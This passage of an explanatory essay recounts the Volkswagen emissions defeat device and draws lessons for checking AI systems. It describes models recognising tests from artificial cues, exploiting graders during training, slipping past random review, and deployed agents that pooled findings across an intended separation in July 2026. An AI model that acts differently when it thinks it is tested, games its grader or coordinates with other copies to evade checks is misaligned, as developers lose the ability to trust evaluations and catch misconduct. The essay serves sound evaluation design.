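### Volkswagen's defeat device

For years, regulators measured car emissions mainly in laboratories. The car ran on rollers, with its steering wheel still, while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. This made results comparable between cars but also made the test easy to recognise.

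From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected when they were undergoing an official emissions test. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015, the software checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the test, the engine ran in a mode that kept nitrogen oxides within the legal limit. Otherwise it switched to a mode that made the exhaust treatment less effective, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

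A team at West Virginia University found the difference between laboratory and road emissions without knowing about the software. Working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, they fitted portable measuring equipment to two diesel Volkswagens and a diesel BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so neither faulty equipment nor the demands of real driving could easily explain the Volkswagens' results.

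These results, published in 2014, showed that there was a problem but did not identify its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but regulators tested them again and still found high emissions. The company admitted using the device in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the device.

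Varying the speeds in the laboratory at random might not have caught Volkswagen, because the car's software could still have recognised the test from the motionless steering wheel. When a system can recognise tests, randomisation works only if the evaluator also varies or removes every cue that distinguishes testing from real use. Road tests removed these cues by measuring the car in real use. Similarly, if someone evaluating an AI system rewrites the questions but leaves the same artificial file names and conveniently placed secrets in every test environment, the system could still use them to recognise the test.

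The European Union had been preparing road tests before the scandal, and they became binding for new types of car in September 2017. The car carries portable equipment on a trip of 90 to 120 minutes that combines town, country and motorway driving. Temperature, altitude and traffic can vary within set limits, so manufacturers know the limits but not the exact test.

The rules still let a diesel car emit more on the road than in the laboratory, where the limit was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The road limit was at first 2.1 times as high, and the EU later cut this factor to 1.43, then to 1.1 for new types of car from September 2023. Even the first factor was a large improvement, since road tests of early diesel cars built to the 80-milligram standard had found average emissions about seven times the limit. But the road limits don't apply outside set ranges of driving conditions,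 for example below −7°C, so manufacturers have less reason to keep emissions low there.

Official figures for carbon dioxide still come from the laboratory, and their gap from real-world emissions is wider. In 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more than their official figures, based on data from the cars' built-in fuel meters. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figures, largely because owners drove on electricity less than the test assumes. That faulty assumption would create a gap even if manufacturers did not cheat.

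### Which conditions for deterrence hold for AI

In these cases, deterrence depended on a penalty that the measured party cared about and a check that it could not easily avoid. The officials in Olken's study knew that auditors were coming but could not avoid them. Where inspectors or police could cover only some places at a time, checks worked better when people could not predict them. Deterrence also lasts longer if the parties don't share what they learn.

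In training, penalties work even on a system that is indifferent to them, because lowering the reward for a behaviour makes it less common. They can also make evasion more common, as fines did among the fish vendors, because a trick that escapes the check still earns its full reward. After deployment, the usual sanctions are retraining or withdrawing the model. A system whose only goal is its score on the current task has no reason to avoid either. Its developer does, just as Volkswagen had reason to avoid a scandal that led to more than €30 billion in fines, settlements and other costs. Penalties after deployment therefore probably deter developers more reliably than they deter models.

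During training, a developer can also make checks hard to foresee by choosing the grader at random after the system has answered. The system may still learn what kinds of check exist and what they all miss. The fish vendors found ways around inspections within a month, and a model in training can make far more attempts. In deployment, the developer can measure real use, as the road tests did. If conversations are picked for review at random after they have ended, nothing in a conversation can reveal whether it will be picked.

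Reviews of this kind are better at catching frequent misconduct than rare misconduct. Suppose reviewers read one conversation in a thousand and recognise misconduct half the time. A model that misbehaves in 10,000 conversations has a 99.3% chance of being caught at least once, while one that misbehaves in a single conversation has a 1 in 2,000 chance, and by then the harm may be done. Where one failure could be catastrophic, a developer therefore needs to check every action before it takes effect.

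Training most clearly fails the condition that those being measured can't pool what they learn. Olken assigned audits to whole groups of neighbouring villages because their officials talked to one another, and he feared that news of an audit in one village would change behaviour in the next. In training, every scored attempt changes the same model, so later attempts can draw on whatever earlier ones revealed about the grader. Deployed copies usually can't see one another's conversations, which makes pooling harder, but the agents that shared their findings in July 2026 got around the separation that OpenAI had intended.
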